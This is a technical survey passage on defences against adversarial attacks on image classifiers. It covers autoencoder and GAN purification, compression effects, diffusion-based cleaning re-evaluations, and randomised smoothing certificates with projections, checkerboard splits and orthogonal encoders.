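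In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated MagNet without seeing the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and searched for perturbations that worked against all of them and also passed their detectors. At least 99% of the results made the real system predict a chosen wrong class. MagNet did make attacks somewhat harder, raising the average L2 perturbation from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

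The same paper shows the encoder's weakness directly in APE-GAN, a network trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. Rebuilding the attacked images amplified the perturbation, and their average distance from the originals rose from 4.3 to 5.8.

Mahfuz and colleagues also recommend choosing among defences at random. On Fashion-MNIST, a Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at all five of their systems at once left an average accuracy of 79.9%, but DeepFool aimed at the same five left only 28%. Perturbations that fool several of the systems therefore exist, and accuracy stayed higher under the Carlini-Wagner attack because it failed to find them.

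*Defense-GAN* (2018) uses no encoder. It takes the generator from a generative adversarial network, trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and searches for the code whose generated image is closest to the input. The paper warns that a poorly trained generator lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found that the generator can produce images that look like one digit but are classified as another. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the method offers no protection in principle. The actual search is imperfect and alters these images, and a practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining robustness comes from errors in the search, which a better attack might overcome.

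### Compression as an amplifier

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, argue that compression can make attacks more effective. They compress the image before the attacker perturbs it, so the compressor cannot filter out the perturbation. They used JPEG, PCA and PatchSVD (a related linear method) with classifiers that had not been retrained on compressed images. The table compares ordinary attacks with attacks after JPEG compression.

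| Classifier and data | Attack | On the original | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | One step | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.01% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | One step | 52.5% | 32.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| Adversarially trained, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 41.2% | 36.7% |

The large ImageNet differences may not come from compression. The paper describes the attack limits as identical, but in its default settings, the attacks after JPEG have at least twice the limit and, for PGD, twice as many steps. The first row is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives a different figure, 23.4%, for the attack on the original. In a separate comparison at four matched limits on CIFAR-100, compressing first lowered accuracy under the one-step attack by a further 0.7 to 3.9 points, although the second row shows the opposite effect.

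The proposed cause is that compression shrinks the region around an image in which the classifier gives the right answer. Evans and colleagues sampled a plane around each of 100 correctly classified images and found that stronger JPEG compression reduced both the share of correct answers and the average margin. This is good evidence that the region shrinks for their classifiers, which were not retrained. Their theorem adds little because it presents the margin divided by the Lipschitz constants as an upper limit on the safe radius, while their argument establishes a lower limit. A lower limit can fall without the true distance to an error changing.

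The experiments did not test learned codes. The margin probably also shrinks when a system passes a blurred reconstruction to an unchanged classifier, because those images are also unlike the classifier's training data. It does not necessarily shrink for a classifier trained on the codes, which can learn new margins. Applying an equal perturbation limit inside a learned code also means little, because the code's scale is arbitrary. An attacker who can alter only the original image needs a perturbation that still has an effect after encoding.

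### Current figures on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training remains the standard for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 98 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, all tested with AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. On average, they classify 87.5% of clean images and 53.4% of attacked images correctly. The most robust model scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% on attacked ones, while the best undefended model scores 99.5% on clean images. *Auto-ART* (2026) includes ten RobustBench models, whose accuracy under attack ranges from 43.2% to 70.7%.

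Bunzel reports that 20 adversarially trained models averaged 91.8% accuracy on clean images and 76.4% under L2 attacks with a limit of 0.5. The best cascade in the 2021 study scored 84.7% and 62.0%, even though it faced a weaker attack with half that limit. It was therefore less accurate and less robust than a typical adversarially trained model.

Diffusion models are the strongest modern method of rebuilding an image before classification. They add random noise to the image and then remove it in many small steps with a trained network. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces how estimates of one such system's accuracy under attack fell on CIFAR-10. The original paper on the system, DiffPure, reported 70.6%. Two re-evaluations with better gradients gave 46.8% and 45.8%, and a test that also controlled the random numbers gave 16.8%. Researchers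 still disagree about that last test, since a real attacker may not know which random numbers the system will draw.

The quality of the gradient matters as much in tests of other defences. In *Keep It Real* (2025), accuracy with a diffusion-based cleaner was 70.7% on clean images. It was 69% under an attack that used approximate gradients, and about 19.9% under one that computed the gradient through the entire defence. *NADD* (2026) uses full gradients and averages over 20 random draws, but this takes so much computation that its test covers only 512 images, which gives a standard error of about two percentage points.

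Liu and Wei also found that cleaning moves attacked images farther from the originals. The average L2 distance rose from 1.1 to 3.6, mostly because of the added randomness. With the random numbers fixed, cleaning shrank a cloud of slightly different inputs from a radius of 1.0 to 0.24, and models that shrank it more gained more genuine robustness. Cleaning mainly shrinks changes that lead away from natural images and largely preserves those that turn one plausible image into another, as PCA does within the subspace it keeps.

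## Guarantees for individual images from noise in a subspace

As attacks improve, a defence's measured accuracy can keep falling, as DiffPure's did. A certificate removes this uncertainty for a single image by proving that no perturbation below a stated size changes the decision. Randomised smoothing, a widely used way to obtain certificates for large networks, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

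### From votes to a certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$. They add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, run $f$ on the result, repeat this many times and output the class that $f$ chose most often. If $f$ chooses that class with probability $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with an L2 length below

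$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the outcome. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that has the same $p$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and it moves the most votes out of the winning region if that region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. In that case, the winning class keeps a share

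$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

of the votes, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. Any other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves the winning class with at least 75% of the votes.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker finds $\delta$, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. It also uses no property of $f$ except $p$, so smoothing works with any classifier, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. However, $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because $f$ might have the flat boundary. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no decisions, and the radius equals the exact distance to the boundary.

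The guarantee ensures only that the decision stays the same, so a guaranteed decision can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with $R \ge r$. Unlike accuracy under a particular attack, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack of that size.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

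For a neural network, $p$ has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the class and 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence limit for $p$, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies are assigned the same class, the certified radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image.

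In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with calculations on the classifier's output probabilities. They report that this reduces the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The loss of clean accuracy is harder to avoid, because the classifier has to recognise noisy images and stronger noise hides more detail. The table gives the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, with the best noise level for each radius.

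| $\sigma$ | Certified L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Smoothing gives much weaker guarantees for L-infinity limits. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that, for a broad range of noise distributions, the largest L-infinity radius smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel digit, an L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only $0.64/\sqrt{784} = 0.023$.

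### Stronger noise in fewer directions

*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses a projection to allow stronger noise. Confining the noise to $r$ of $n$ directions shortens it by a factor of $\sqrt{n/r}$. If the image lies close to the subspace spanned by those $r$ directions, $\sigma$ can therefore grow by the same factor without making the noise longer than it was before the projection. For 40 components of a 784-pixel digit, the factor is 4.4, and every certified radius would grow by the same factor if $p$ stayed the same.

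But $p$ may change, because the noise becomes 4.4 times as strong in the directions that the classifier uses. Awasthi and colleagues also show that adding noise within the subspace is equivalent to adding it to every pixel and then projecting. The method is therefore ordinary smoothing of a classifier that begins with a projection, and the usual certificate applies. As before, the projection does not help a linear classifier with fixed weights in the subspace, but it can help a network that noise in the deleted directions would otherwise disturb.

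Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 of the 1,024 principal components in each colour channel, which gives a factor of 2.26. They got the best results with half that factor, so the noise in each kept direction was only 1.13 times as strong as in the system without a projection, and its total length was half as great. At the same $p$, this enlarges the radius by 13%, and any further gain has to come from a higher $p$.

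The gain was still substantial. Awasthi and colleagues compared their method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with smoothed classifiers that had the same adversarial training but no projection. When required to certify at least 35% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, the projected system had a clean accuracy of about 65%, compared with about 50% for the system without a projection. At very small radii, the system without a projection did better, which they attribute to the detail lost in PCA.

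### Translating the radius to L-infinity

A projection $\Pi$ can also reduce the loss in going from an L2 to an L-infinity guarantee. The relevant quantity is

$$\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le1}\|\Pi\delta\|_2,$$

the greatest length that a perturbation can have after projection if no coordinate changes by more than 1. Dividing the L2 radius by this number gives a valid L-infinity radius. Without a projection, the number is $\sqrt n$, or 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image. With a projection to $r$ dimensions, it can be as low as $\sqrt r$.

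Computing the number exactly is intractable in general, and an estimate that is too low would make the certificate false, so Awasthi and colleagues developed a fast algorithm that always returns a valid upper bound. They searched for a suitable projection by combining ordinary principal components with sparse ones and obtained a bound of 30.2 for CIFAR-10. With this bound, an L2 radius of 0.5 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.017 instead of 0.009.

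However, this limit applies to the coefficients of a discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, not to the pixels. Making every pixel of one colour channel brighter by 0.01 changes a single coefficient by 0.32. In pixel space, the subspace would probably have to include something close to uniform brightness, which is a major source of variation in photographs. Because a uniform direction involves every pixel equally, it would raise the number back to about $\sqrt n$. The result is therefore not comparable with the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 on pixels.

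### A cylinder instead of a ball

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, project the image onto its leading principal components, add noise to the code, rebuild an image from each noisy code and classify it. If the code has a certified radius $R$, the decision is safe from every perturbation with

$$\|W\delta\|_2\le R.$$

This region is a cylinder. It extends a distance $R$ from the image along the kept directions and is bounded along the deleted directions only where pixels reach black or white.

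To check whether the deleted directions matter, Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, trained with some noise, by perturbing images only along low-variance components. With an L-infinity limit roughly four times as large, these attacks succeeded about as often as unrestricted ones. Random noise of the same size did much less damage.

They then compared ordinary smoothing with projected smoothing on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit on the length of the perturbation's high-variance part. The table gives accuracy under attack at three L-infinity limits. Projected smoothing has only one column because its accuracy was the same at all three.

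| Largest high-variance part | Ordinary, 8/255 | Ordinary, 16/255 | Ordinary, 32/255 | Projected, any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 71% | 59% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 50% | 39% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 28% | 20% | 35% |

Raising the L-infinity limit gives the attacker more freedom in the low-variance directions, which reduces the accuracy of ordinary smoothing but not of projected smoothing. Both lose accuracy quickly as the high-variance part grows. With a limit of 8/255 and a high-variance part of up to 1.0, their accuracy is practically equal. The projection therefore protects mainly against changes in the directions it deletes.

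### Certified volume and the worst direction

A cylinder has no single radius, so Pfrommer and colleagues compare certified regions by volume, counting only the part that contains valid images. They kept 450 of 3,072 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN. The last column for each dataset in the table gives the radius of a ball with the median volume. ANCER, an earlier method, adapts the noise to each image and certifies ellipsoids. Its figures are optimistic because the comparison omits a step that ANCER's proof requires.

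| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | Median volume | Equivalent radius | SVHN clean | Median volume | Equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | $10^{-4377}$ | 0.5 | 92.6% | $10^{-4280}$ | 0.5 |
| ANCER | 87.4% | $10^{-3881}$ | 0.7 | 91.2% | $10^{-4031}$ | 0.7 |
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | $10^{-3175}$ | 1.2 | 91.4% | $10^{-1578}$ | 4.1 |

On CIFAR-10, projected smoothing enlarges the certified volume by a factor of $10^{1202}$ and lowers clean accuracy by two points. The factor is so large because a ball's volume grows with the 3,072nd power of its radius, so making the radius only 2.5 times as large would increase the volume by as much.

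Even that comparison overstates the cylinder's protection, because an attacker will choose the direction in which it is narrowest. Consider an image with two pixels. A strip 1 long that extends 0.01 to either side of the image has an area of 0.02, while a disc of radius 0.05 has an area of about 0.008. The strip has more than twice the area, but an attacker can leave it with a perturbation a fifth as long. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the certified radii in the code were about the same as those of ordinary smoothing, so the guarantee in the worst direction hardly changed.

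The volume figures also contain almost no information about that radius. For an image with $d$ pixels and $k$ kept components, Pfrommer and colleagues use the lower bound

$$V\ge\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{\Gamma(k/2+1)}\,R^k\,(1-2R-2t)^{d-k},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The number $t$ depends on the image and the projection. It measures how far the most extreme pixel must stay from mid-grey, however one changes the image along the deleted directions. Beyond $R = k(1-2t)/(2d)$, this bound falls as $R$ grows, so they replace any larger radius with this value.

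With $t = 0.4$, which the paper describes as typical, the cut-off for CIFAR-10 is 0.015. Every image with a larger certified radius gets the same volume, about $10^{-3160}$, whether its radius is 0.02 or 2. The reported median is $10^{-3175}$. The comparison by volume therefore mostly reflects how many directions the projection deletes and how far the pixel limits allow movement along them.

### A larger radius from two half-images

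Working in fewer dimensions can also increase the radius itself. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divide the pixels of an image between two smaller images in a checkerboard pattern. A separate smoothed classifier handles each half, and the system adds up their vote shares. If the winning class has probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the certified radius is

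$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)+\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big).$$

For $p_1 = p_2 = p$, this is $\sqrt2$ times the ordinary radius, because the attacker has to split the perturbation between the two halves. The benefit depends on whether a classifier can do nearly as well with half the pixels, which is plausible for photographs because neighbouring pixels are similar.

On CIFAR-10, with ordinary noise training and the best of the tested noise levels, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy from 76.2% to 83.4%. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at the same radius rose from 48.4% to 52.0%. No direction in pixel space is deleted, so these gains apply to every perturbation within the radius.

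Xia and colleagues motivate the method with an upper bound on the L2 radius that contains a factor of $1/\sqrt d$. But the bound also contains a typical length of the noise, which grows as $\sqrt d$ for a fixed $\sigma$, so having many pixels does not by itself rule out a large L2 radius. Cohen and colleagues argue that higher resolution can even help, because a larger image remains recognisable under stronger noise.

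### Certificates in learned codes

If a learned encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most $K$, a certified radius $R_z$ in the code guarantees a radius of $R_z/K$ in pixel space. PCA has $K = 1$. In the earlier linear VAE with $\beta = 1$, the gain reached 5, so a code radius of 0.64 would guarantee a pixel radius of only 0.13. A contractive penalty does not establish a value for $K$, because it limits the Jacobian only at the training images.

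*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) builds the encoder from layers that never increase distances, which gives $K = 1$. Only the layers after the encoder have to process the noisy copies, so certification is faster.

| Data, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Noise added to | Average certified radius | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
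| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.472 | 80.8% | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Code | 0.444 | 77.6% | 7.9 |
| ImageNet | Pixels | 0.654 | 73.9% | 99.8 |
| ImageNet | Code | 0.532 | 69.7% | 47.9 |

The time saving comes from running fewer layers rather than from compression, since the CIFAR-10 code has 32,768 numbers, more than ten times as many as the image. An encoder that preserved every distance exactly could not shorten the code, because it could not give two different images the same code. A compressing encoder can only be guaranteed not to increase distances, and this restriction reduces accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues extended the restricted part of the network from 9 to 13 of its 18 layers, accuracy without noise fell from 86.9% to 79.4%.

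A classifier that votes over a VAE's sampled codes resembles a smoothed classifier, but a VAE's noise changes with the image, while the formula for $R$ assumes fixed noise. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) builds on Lipschitz-based certificates for classifiers, but studies the stability of a VAE's codes and reconstructions rather than of class labels.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, confirm that a fixed projection applied after the noise keeps the ordinary certificate, and that a learned encoder needs a verified bound on how far a perturbation can move the code.

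They also identify an easy mistake to make with systems that reject suspicious inputs. Suppose a system discards nine out of ten noisy copies of an image, and one class gets 90% of the votes among the rest. Only 9% of all copies were both kept and assigned to that class, and the proof applies to this 9%. The share discarded can change as the image changes, so putting 0.9 into the formula can certify a radius within which errors occur.

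Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 system that keeps only noisy copies classified with more than 90% confidence. The system's faulty calculation certified 60.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, and a valid one certified 32.0%. Without the filter, the figure was 39.2%. For 12 of 128 images chosen in advance, they confirmed that the decision changed inside the supposedly safe radius. An autoencoder front end that discards noisy copies with a high reconstruction error would need the same correction.
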